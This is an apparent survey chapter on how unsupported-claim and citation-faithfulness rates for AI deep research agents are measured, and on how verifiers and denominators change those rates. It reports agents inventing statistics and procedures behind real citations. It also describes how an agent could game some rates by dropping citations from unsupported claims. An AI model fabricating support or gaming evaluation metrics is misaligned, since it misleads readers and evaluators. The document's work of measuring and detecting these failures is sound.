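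Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source also influenced the statement, and they propose two tests for that influence. In the first, an evaluator changes the relevant information in the cited document. If the evaluator changed 1962 to 1971 in the engineering history of the Arnel dam, a model that had relied on the history should now answer 1971, or use other evidence or its memory instead. A model that still answered 1962 and cited the altered history would fail. In the second test, the evaluator adds irrelevant documents, which should not change the citations as long as the answer stays the same.

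Wallat and colleagues tried a version of the test with irrelevant text on Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended them to other documents. When the model generated the same statement again, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for documents the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

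These results show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document. The 57% figure covers only documents the team had altered, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized, although Wallat and colleagues' abstract gives that impression. A relevant document might also have supported the statement before the team added the phrase, in which case citing it would be reasonable. Wallat and colleagues note that the test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, which they could not confirm without examining the model's internal states.

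### Where to look for the evidence

A verdict also depends on which sources the verifier checks. It can read only the source cited for the claim, all the sources cited in the answer, or everything the agent retrieved. If none of these supports the claim, the model may have produced it from memory.

Amani and colleagues searched in this order. They used conversations donated by 613 people and answers to 1,000 prompts they sent directly to the four companies' models. A judge model split the answers into atomic claims and compared each with the text of the web pages. The attached citation supported 30% to 46% of the claims, and other citations in the same answer supported a substantial further share. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of all claims had support only in pages the agent had retrieved but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any of these places.

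A claim is faithful but unsupported if only uncited pages back it. Counting the whole pool as evidence would lower the measured rate of unsupported claims, but it would not help a reader who sees only the citations.

The study cannot establish where the claims came from. A claim that matches an uncited page might have come from the model's training, and a claim without a match might have come from a page that the judge failed to recognize as support. Amani and colleagues found that claims without a match were less accurate. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the attached citation supported them, 3.35 when another citation did, 3.33 when an uncited page did, and 2.84 when no source did. These scores came from a judge model that was within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time, so the small differences among claims with a source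 deserve little weight.

### How systems with several steps lose support

Deep research agents often write from intermediate text rather than directly from their sources. One agent may summarize web pages, another may turn the summaries into notes, and a third may write the report from the notes. Any of them can add an unsupported detail or drop a citation, and later agents may never see the original page.

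Comparing the final claim with each intermediate text separately is not enough to find the error, because several texts may together support a claim that none of them supports alone. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 to expand into healthcare. One intermediate text may mention the first purchase, another the second, and a third the healthcare strategy.

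VeriTrail records the whole process as a graph, in which each text is a node and arrows lead from the inputs of a step to its output. It then works backwards from each claim in the final text:

1. A model selects sentences from the texts that went directly into the final one, choosing those that strongly imply that the claim or part of it is true or false. The program accepts only sentences that exist in those texts.
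2. A model uses this evidence to judge the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive".
3. VeriTrail moves back to the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. After a "not fully supported" verdict, it goes back to the inputs of all the texts it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches the original sources or a preset number of consecutive "not fully supported" verdicts.

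Suppose a system summarizes each chapter of a book, combines these into summaries of longer parts, and writes a final summary from the part summaries. If a part summary and a chapter summary both support a claim in the final summary but the chapter does not, VeriTrail traces the error to the chapter summary. If the part summaries don't support the claim, it traces the error to the final step.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. Its balanced accuracy was about 84% on the books and between 76% and 83% on the news, depending on when it stopped. A simpler method, which retrieved similar source passages and judged the claim against them, reached at most 76.5% on the books and 74% on the news. Stopping after one negative verdict caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims about books, but fewer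 than half of the claims it rejected were unsupported. Stopping after three negative verdicts caught 71%, and about three quarters of the rejections were correct.

For the book summaries, VeriTrail placed 47% of the errors it found in the third of four stages and 32% in the last, so checking only the final step would have missed most of them. These percentages come from a few dozen unsupported claims, checked repeatedly with different settings. The human annotators judged whether each claim was faithful, but not where its error began.

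### Assigning errors to agents

VeriTrail asks whether a claim is faithful to the sources, regardless of its citations. Hirsch and colleagues trace lost citations as well. They compare each sentence an agent writes with the inputs that agent received, on the assumption that those inputs are correct, and distinguish four errors:

- **Hallucination:** the inputs do not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the inputs support it, but only with information that had no citation.
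- **Uncited output:** the necessary inputs had citations, and the agent dropped them all.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some citations but not enough to support the sentence.

One agent, for example, cited a press release for PwC's $1 billion investment in AI and added that this was about 0.5% of the company's annual fee income. The percentage came from documents the agent did not cite.

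To trace an error in the final report, Hirsch and colleagues start with the agent that wrote the sentence containing it. If the agent's inputs don't support that sentence, they assign the error to that agent and stop. Otherwise, they find the input sentences that support the claim and repeat the test on the agents that wrote those. They applied the method to three open-source systems, using 20 research tasks. In each system, an orchestrator directs the other agents and assembles the report.

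| System | Orchestrator's sentences with a mistake | Final-report errors that began with the orchestrator | Final-report errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 30.9% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 16.8% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 92.5% | 100% | 95% |

AI-Q's researcher agents, which write notes for the orchestrator, made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences but accounted for only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports. This is partly because many notes never reach the report. The tracing procedure also lowers the researchers' share, because it works backward from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the procedure attributes the error to the orchestrator.

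Agents that summarized a single page were the most reliable, with mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of their output. TrajectoryKit used one small model for every role, and its orchestrator often attached invented statistics to real sources. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's strength matters more than how the agents are arranged, but they did not run the same system with different models to test this.

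Early errors could become harder to notice by the time they reached the report. In one case, an AI-Q researcher agent wrote a note containing an invented procedure for scheduling changes to a computing cluster, including commands that did not exist, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator reduced the procedure to a vague recommendation and kept the link. The recommendation was faithful to the note, so only a check of the researcher agent's inputs revealed the invention.

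The method chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences. Its diagnoses were still good enough for Hirsch and colleagues to devise two repairs for AI-Q, which they tested separately on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher agents' notes with excerpts from the pages they cited, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% without noticeably changing report quality. After either repair, about 30% of the sentences that needed a citation still lacked adequate support.

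## How the rate of unsupported claims is computed

After their repairs, Hirsch and colleagues found failures in about 30% of the sentences that needed a citation. The rate would have been lower if they had divided the same number of failures by the total number of sentences in the reports. Any unsupported claim rate depends on which outcomes the evaluator counts as failures and which claims go into the denominator, and these choices can affect the rate more than the quality of the report does.

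### One report, four rates

Suppose a deep research agent writes a report with 20 claims, and an evaluator tries to check each one against its citation.

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| No citation | 4 |
| Citation with a dead link | 2 |
| Checkable, fully supported | 10 |
| Checkable, partly supported | 2 |
| Checkable, not supported | 2 |

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes four measures that fit such a report. The measures cover only "material" claims, meaning those whose truth or wording could affect what a reader concludes or does. N is the number of these claims, N₂ is the number that their evidence fully supports, N_A is the number whose evidence the evaluator could open and assess, and N_M is the number with no evidence attached.

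- Claim support rate = N₂ / N = 10/20 = 50%
- Assessment coverage = N_A / N = 14/20 = 70%
- Missing-binding rate = N_M / N = 4/20 = 20%
- Conditional support rate = N₂ / N_A = 10/14 = 71%

The claim support rate equals assessment coverage times the conditional support rate. A rate of 50% could therefore come from a report whose sources all open but support only half the claims, or from one in which half the claims have no usable source and the other half are supported. Ozturk and Aydiner make the claim support rate their main measure because a system can't raise it by leaving claims uncited or by citing pages that nobody can open. They recommend reporting the conditional rate only alongside coverage. They have proposed this protocol but not yet applied it to any system's output.

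An evaluator who wants a rate of unsupported claims can get at least four from the same 20 claims.

| Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 2/20 = 10% | For what share of all claims did the evaluator open the source and find no support? |
| 2/14 = 14% | When the source opens, how often does it give the claim no support? |
| 4/14 = 29% | When the source opens, how often does it fail to establish the whole claim? |
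| 10/20 = 50% | For what share of all claims will a reader who follows the citations not find full support? |

A fifth way to compute the rate is to count a claim as unsupported if the evidence is missing, insufficient or contrary, but as unverifiable if the link is dead. This gives 8/20, or 40%.

An agent can also lower some of these rates without making its report more accurate. If it deletes the citations from the two unsupported claims and leaves the text alone, the 10% and 14% rates drop to zero and the 29% rate drops to 17% (2/12), while the 40% and 50% rates stay the same. The report is also harder to check without those citations.

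### Partial support, unreachable pages and refusals

Papers can also use the same word for different counts. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) sorts claims into supported, unsupported, contradicted, overstated and excluded. It reports separate rates for unsupported and contradicted claims, and its "hallucination rate" is the sum of the two. Excluded claims are not counted in the denominator.

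How partly supported claims are counted can change the rate more than anything else. *Verifiable by Construction* asked models to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes, and had a judge model assess the claims whose quotes were genuine. The quotes from GPT-5.4 mini fully supported 62.4% of its claims and at least partly supported 99.5%. Its unsupported rate is therefore about 38% if partly supported claims count as unsupported, and 0.5% if they don't. The share of fully supported claims was 77% for claims shorter than 25 words and 52% for those of 35 words or more, while the share with at least partial support hardly changed. A model that puts more into each sentence will therefore look worse if only full support counts.

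Pages that the evaluator can't open raise a similar problem. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a judge model marked 2.74% of 6,852 citations as unverifiable, and in about a quarter of those cases its reasoning mentioned that the site had refused access. Part of that figure therefore measures publishers' access policies. (Audits of papers against run records face the same choice when they decide whether to pool missing records with mismatches.)

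The effect was much larger for GPT-5.1 in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026). Reddit pages made up 18% of the model's links, and Reddit restricts automated checks. The researchers opened some of the pages by hand, found that they worked, and counted all Reddit links as live, which gave GPT-5.1 a link failure rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

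Counting refusals in the total number of responses can reverse a ranking. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to supply references. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate of any model, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, the rate was 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 13.0% and almost never declined. Opus is safer for someone who would accept a refusal, but a reference it provides is more likely to be invented than one from Sonnet.

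### Averages, counts and whole reports

An evaluator scoring several reports can either pool all their claims or compute a rate for each report and average the rates. If one report has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 90 claims, half of them supported, then 55% of the pooled claims are supported, but the average support rate per report is 75%. Pooling gives each claim equal weight, so longer reports count for more, while averaging gives each report equal weight. The two results differ when long reports have higher or lower support rates than short ones.

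In *Attribute or Abstain*, Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026) found a large gap between the pooled rate and the average by question. They put 150 questions about companies in six African markets to three systems that used the same language model. For Konexium, a multi-step agent, the cited page supported 39% of all claims pooled together, but 68% when averaged by question. Asked about a named company, Konexium often listed other firms instead, sometimes more than a dozen, and every claim about those firms counted as an error. These long lists dominated the pooled claims, whereas the average gave each question with claims equal weight. On another 45 questions, Konexium did no research and made no claims, so those questions were left out of the average instead of lowering it. Gibba and colleagues report both figures, but they chose the average as their headline after seeing the labels.

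The two simpler systems scored 98% either way. They filled in short facts, such as a company's city or website, from a few retrieved pages, which is far easier than writing a report. Konexium's 39% also reflects a strict rule in the written guidelines, which counted claims about firms nobody had asked about as errors. Human annotators had marked many of these claims as supported because the cited page did describe the firm.

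A reader may care more about whether a report contains any errors than about the average claim. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, gave four agents the official filings of 30 companies and had them write 1,440 memos. An automated checker compared 77,272 claims with the same filings. Depending on the agent, the filings contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of claims, but 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

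If every claim had the same probability p of being contradicted, independently of the others, the chance of at least one contradiction among n claims would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

About 1.77% of the agent Codex's claims were contradicted, and its memos averaged about 63 claims each, so the formula predicts that 68% of them would contain a contradiction. The actual share was 37%, because the errors clustered in fewer memos. An affected Codex memo contained three contradicted claims on average, compared with about one and a half for the other agents. As a result, Codex had the highest error rate by claim and the lowest by memo.

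The 1.8% is also narrow because it excludes claims that the checker could only partly verify (another 27% for Codex) or could not resolve (5%). Counting these would raise Codex's rate to about 34%. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they checked, but the paper's audit of the "verified" label still has placeholders instead of results, so the contradiction figures are more trustworthy than the verified ones.

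Some benchmarks also count citations instead of only calculating a share. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, collected reports on 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, in the spring of 2025. A judge model extracted each statement together with the page it cited, merged duplicates, and decided whether the page supported the statement. If s is the number of supported pairs in a report and u is the number of all pairs, the benchmark's FACT measure has two parts:

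- citation accuracy = the average of s / u over all tasks, counting a report without citations as zero
- effective citations = the total of s over all tasks, divided by the number of tasks

| Deep research agent | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 40.8 |

The effective citations metric favors reports with more citations. Gemini had more than three times as many effective citations as Perplexity, but the two columns together imply that a typical Gemini report also has roughly 25 unsupported pairs, compared with three or four in a Perplexity report. A user who wants many leads might prefer Gemini, while someone who has to check every citation might not. Neither part of FACT covers uncited claims, except in a report that has no citations.

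### Statements, citations and links

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, measured both statements and citations. They put 303 questions to public search engines and deep research agents in August 2025. Most were debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A judge model split each answer into statements. The software then built two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. The citation grid marks the sources that a statement cites, and the support grid marks the sources that support it. Three of the measures are:

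- unsupported statements = relevant statements with no mark in the support grid / all relevant statements
- citation accuracy = cells marked in both grids / cells marked in the citation grid
- citation thoroughness = cells marked in both grids / cells marked in the support grid

The paper's worked example has five sources and seven statements, six of them relevant to the question. The statements carry seven citations, and four of these lead to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7. The support grid has ten marks, so thoroughness is 4/10. Only one relevant statement has no support from any source, so the unsupported rate is 1/6. The sixth statement cites the wrong source, but another source on the list supports it. It counts as supported, with an inaccurate citation, and a reader would have to search the list to find its evidence.

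| Deep research mode | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | One-sided debate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% | 54.7% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% | 80.1% |
| You.com | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% | 63.1% |

An answer is one-sided if it has no statements for the position in the question or no statements against it. One-sidedness is separate from support, because every sentence of a one-sided answer can have a good source. In ordinary search modes, between 23% and 47% of statements were unsupported, and most of the deep research modes did worse.

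Some of these numbers may be unreliable. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, but two systems in their results fall below 40%, and their text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% while their table gives 50.3%. For GPT-5's deep research mode and two other systems, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%, which would be an odd coincidence for two separate measures. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. More than half of its citations were accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support, so nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to irrelevant statements such as introductions. The study also left out the roughly 15% of pages that its software could not read, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported.

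Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, counted sentence-citation pairs. They ran 14 models as deep research agents on questions from two existing benchmarks. A program found the citations in each report and matched them to sentences. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to the uncited sentences before it. They then tested whether each pair's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. A pair failed the last test if the page contradicted the facts or omitted them, or if the judge model's verdict was uncertain.

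| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts | Questions with a cited report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 16.7% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the page supported the fact in only 39% to 77% of pairs.

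The denominator includes only reports that the models produced. This inflates the score of Pixtral Large, which scored higher on facts than GPT-5.4 but wrote a cited report for only one question in six. If a missing report counted as zero, as it does in FACT, Pixtral's score would fall to roughly 9%.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make.

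| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average fall of "approximately 42%", but this is the average of two drops in percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. At every depth, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models with too many sources lose track of which fact came from which source. That is plausible, but the counting method may explain part of the fall. A sentence that combines facts from three pages counts as three pairs, and all three fail if each page supports only a third of the sentence. Agents that read more may write more such sentences. The tables also don't give the number of pairs behind each percentage,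 and an agent with only two tool calls can't have cited many pages.

Rao and colleagues checked whether the web addresses in reports worked, but not what the pages said. They tested each distinct address in reports that ten models and agents, most of them from 2025, produced for the *DeepResearch Bench* tasks. If an address failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not, although the archive may have missed some real pages. Between 5% and 18% of addresses failed, and 3% to 13% were classified as hallucinated.

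The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their pooled addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. The pooled rate mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the addresses and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models. The simple average of the two agents' rates is 8.4%, but with only two agents, neither this average nor the pooled rate is strong evidence about deep research in general.

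Invented links are also the easiest of these failures to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the models replaced or removed most of the bad ones, and the share of failing links fell below 1%. The more recent chat assistants that Amani and colleagues studied invented only 1% to 2% of their links to begin with.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Perplexity's deep research agent had a citation accuracy of 90% in *DeepResearch Bench* and 58% in *DeepTRACE*. Gemini's had 81% and 50%. The two studies used different questions and judge models, and they differed in how they split reports into statements and treated duplicates. The products may also have changed in the few months between the studies. The published figures don't show how much each of these factors contributed to the gap. Other studies differ even in what they count.

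| Study | Denominator | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | distinct statement–page pairs, averaged by task | the page supports the statement | 78–90% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | relevant statements | no listed source supports the statement | 12.5–97.5% |
| Onweller and colleagues | sentence–citation pairs in completed reports | the page supports the facts | 39–77% for the leading companies' models |
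| Rao and colleagues | distinct web addresses | the address fails and has no archived copy | 3–13% |
| Luo and colleagues | all claims in a memo | the filings contradict the claim | 1.2–1.8% |
| Gibba and colleagues | claims whose cited page opens | the page supports the claim about the right company | 39–98% |

The error rates for investment memos and deep research reports in this table were measured differently, so they don't show that the memos are thirty times as reliable. The memo agents received a fixed set of documents, and their rate includes only claims that those documents contradict. A claim that the documents never mention would fail Onweller and colleagues' test but would not count as an error in the memos.

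The mix of questions can change a rate even if the system and the definition stay the same. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked models whether earlier papers had already studied a research question. Three models, including OpenAI's Astra, described 18% to 24% of the papers in one lower grade of similarity as near matches. As truly close papers became rarer, these exaggerations made up a larger share of the models' claims.

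The error rate can depend heavily on how many of the papers are close. Suppose a model recognizes every close paper and wrongly describes 20% of the others as close. If 50 out of 100 papers are close, it reports 60 near matches, of which 10 are wrong, an error rate of 17%. If only five are close, it reports 24 near matches, of which 19 are wrong, an error rate of 79%. The model is no worse in the second case, but the set of papers is harder. A benchmark of obscure or very new questions would raise every system's error rate in the same way.

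Comparing two systems fairly requires the same questions, the same unit and the same rules for partial support, unreachable pages and missing reports. Studies that use different rules could still make their results easier to convert by publishing the number of claims with each label. *CompareDR* (2026) has most of the labels needed for this. Its judge model marks a claim's citation as supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material or not cited, and is not allowed to treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction. It judges separately whether the claim is true, and may use other sources to do so. With the counts for each label, a reader could calculate the 50% rate from the 20-claim example. The other four rates would require a separate label for dead links, because "insufficient material" covers both pages that failed to load and pages that opened but gave the claim no support.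 The counts would still depend on the judge that assigned the labels, and *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats the unsupported rate as a function of both the reports and the verifier.

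## How much the rate depends on the checker

An evaluator can measure how much the rate depends on the verifier by keeping the reports fixed and changing only the verifier. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, by Goo, Kim and colleagues, does this with cited answers from four open models, two each from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families. The models answered questions that draw on several scientific papers, either on their own or with the prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two published systems for answering questions from the literature. Five verifiers then judged the same answers.

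The measured unsupported rate was about 3% with the most lenient verifier and 14% to 18% with the strictest. Part of that difference comes from the prompts, because the 3% is for the models working on their own, and the two systems' prompts added a few points under every verifier. But on the same answers, the rate was still three to six times as high with the strictest verifier as with the most lenient.

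Goo and colleagues first tested the verifiers on 208 pairs from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that people have labeled against paper abstracts.

| Verifier | Recall on supported claims | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's own citation judge | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 0.30 | 0.96 |
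| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 |

AttrScore accepts 90% of the supported claims but also nearly half of the unsupported ones. DeBERTa accepts hardly any unsupported claims but rejects three out of four supported ones. The two are about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Given a random claim of each kind, AttrScore scores the supported one higher 88% of the time, DeBERTa 90% and GPT-4o 87%. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from the score each verifier requires to accept a claim.

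### Which citations to flag

Two verifiers could report similar rates and still object to different sentences. Goo and colleagues compared three of the verifiers on 300 cited sentences, using a measure of agreement for each class. For unsupported citations, it is twice the number that both verifiers flag, divided by the total number of flags from the two. Agreement on what was supported ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, and agreement on what to flag only from 0.27 to 0.30. The published percentages imply these counts:

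| Pair | Flags from each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 |

The top row understates how well AttrScore and DeBERTa agree, because AttrScore flagged only 13 citations and DeBERTa flagged 53. Their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39 even if DeBERTa had flagged all 13, and it flagged 9 of them. The disagreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o is more troubling. They flagged similar numbers of citations and could have reached 0.79, but they had only five flags in common. Correcting every sentence that one of them flagged would leave most of the other's flags unaddressed.

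*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found a similar gap in an audit of Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from users' comments. A version of MiniCheck marked 28.8% of 2,000 atomic claims as unsupported, and GPT-4o-mini marked 11.0% of the same claims. At least one marked 31.1%, and both marked 8.7%, so here MiniCheck flagged most of the claims that GPT-4o-mini did. Answers about finance had the highest unsupported rate with both verifiers, at 37.5% with one and 13.5% with the other. Rankings may therefore change less than rates when the verifier changes, at least when every group of claims comes from the same system.

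### Evidence the verifier never saw

Some of the difference between checkers comes from how much of each source they see rather than how they judge it. To save time or money, an evaluator may give the verifier only the beginning of each source. Goo and colleagues warn that this can inflate the unsupported rate severalfold, and they had to correct such a cut in their own setup for GPT-4o. The two smaller verifiers in their comparison now read each passage in overlapping windows of 600 characters and accept a claim if any window supports it. A claim whose evidence lies in two distant parts of the passage could still be marked unsupported.

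The same mistake reversed a published result. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems that answered questions about 24 papers. One retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a model had compiled from them. The scoring script cut off evidence at 1,500 characters, which shortened the evidence for 128 of the first system's 132 cited claims. It shortened none of the second system's evidence, because the wiki excerpts were much shorter.

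| Verdict on cited claims | Evidence given to the judge | Retrieved passages | Compiled wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | first 1,500 characters | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| Supported | full text | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| Unsupported | first 1,500 characters | 34.1% | 6.2% |
| Unsupported | full text | 12.1% | 7.1% |

The wiki's large lead in supported claims became a deficit. To rule out random variation, Cochran reran the judge on the shortened passages, and the first system's rates stayed close to the original ones.

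Even the corrected judge was a poor substitute for human annotators. Two annotators agreed with each other on 94 of 100 sampled claims, but the judge agreed with one on only 69 and with the other on 65. It was too strict: in every remaining disagreement, it rejected a claim that the annotator had accepted. Other judges can be too lenient, so the direction of error can't be assumed in advance. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language-model evaluator also agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, but the model was more lenient than the researchers in 85% of the disagreements.

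### From the measured rate to the true rate

If a verifier's errors are known, it is easy to work out how they change the rate. Let u be the true share of unsupported claims. The verifier flags two groups. It wrongly rejects a share of the supported claims, equal to 1 minus its recall, and it correctly rejects a share of the unsupported claims, equal to its specificity. Therefore

measured rate = (1 − recall)(1 − u) + specificity × u.

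The invented verifier from the opening section had a recall of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and 20 of its 100 claims were unsupported. The formula gives 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 14%, which matches the 14 claims the verifier rejected. The verifier understated the true rate of 20% because it missed ten unsupported claims and wrongly rejected only four supported ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula for accuracy to show that the direction of the error depends on the texts as well as the judge. If a judge accepts 90% of supported claims and flags 70% of unsupported ones, the measured rate is 10% + 0.6u, where u is the true rate of unsupported claims. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is 25%. Below that, the measured rate is too high, so a true rate of 5% would appear as 13%. Above it, the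 measured rate is too low, so a true rate of 60% would appear as 46%.

Solving for u gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

u = (measured rate − (1 − recall)) / (recall + specificity − 1).

For the invented verifier, this is (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.45, or 20%, the true rate. It would be tempting to correct the rates from Goo and colleagues in the same way, using the figures from SciFact. For DeBERTa, a recall of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.97 give

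measured rate = 0.75(1 − u) + 0.97u = 0.75 + 0.22u.

Even if every citation were supported, DeBERTa should have flagged 75% of them, but it flagged 14% to 18%. Putting 18% into the correction gives an impossible true rate of about −260%. GPT-4o should have flagged at least 54% of the 300 sentences but flagged about 7%. Even AttrScore, which had a predicted minimum of 10%, flagged well below that percentage.

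DeBERTa's recall must therefore have been much higher on the models' answers than on SciFact. If at most 10% of the citations were unsupported, its recall on the answers was at least 0.8. Perhaps the models stayed closer to the wording of their sources than SciFact's claims do, which would make support easier to recognize. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise in the measured rate to strict verifiers rejecting good citations, and they point to the recall of 0.25. That explanation is plausible, but a recall of 0.25 can't apply to these answers, and without human labels for them nobody can say how much of the rise such rejections explain.

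Lee and colleagues state that the correction works if the judge has the same recall and specificity on the labeled sample as on the texts under evaluation, even if the two sets contain different shares of errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's recall and specificity can differ between two models answering the same questions. The correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, which measures how well a judge separates right from wrong answers. On biology exam questions, one judge scored 0.09 on this measure for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using shared error rates to correct both models' results then produced an apparently confident but wrong ranking, with the better model below the worse one.

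A small denominator also magnifies sampling error. DeBERTa's denominator on SciFact is 0.22, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes about 4.5 points in the corrected rate. The safest remedy is to have people label a sample of each system's own output, but this is expensive. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 labels to narrow the confidence interval to less than ten percentage points, and an interval that wide would be of little use for a rate near 5%.

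### A threshold with a guaranteed catch rate

Goo and colleagues don't try to recover the true rate. They instead set a limit on how many unsupported citations get past the verifier, using a statistical technique called split conformal prediction. It needs a verifier that gives each citation a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim. The procedure has four steps:

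1. Collect n citations that people have labeled unsupported, and let the verifier score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the share of unsupported citations to catch, 1 − α, and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Take the kth lowest score as the threshold τ, and flag every new citation that scores τ or less.

Suppose nine unsupported citations have the scores 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.18, 0.24, 0.29, 0.38 and 0.55, and the evaluator wants to catch 80%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.38. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The rule catches the citation if its score takes one of the first eight places, which has a probability of 80%. This holds however inaccurate the verifier is, but with a bad verifier the evaluator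 has to set a higher threshold, which flags more good citations.

Catching 90% would require the highest score, 0.55. For 95%, k would be 10, but there is no tenth score, so the evaluator would have to flag everything or collect more labels. Using n + 1 instead of n matters most in small samples. With 25 labeled citations and a target of 90%, the threshold from this procedure caught 92% in tests, while one taken directly from the sample caught 85%. With 200 labels, the difference almost disappeared.

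The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so it can fail for an unlucky sample. It also does not cover how many flagged citations are unsupported or whether a study's conclusion is correct. In a separate test, the verifier's verdicts did not track whether conclusions were correct. Before sending a flagged citation to a person, the system looks for another passage to cite. A keyword search proposes one, and the verifier checks it, because a passage that contradicts a claim can share as many words with it as one that supports it. In the models' actual answers, most of the flagged claims had no support in any of the available passages.

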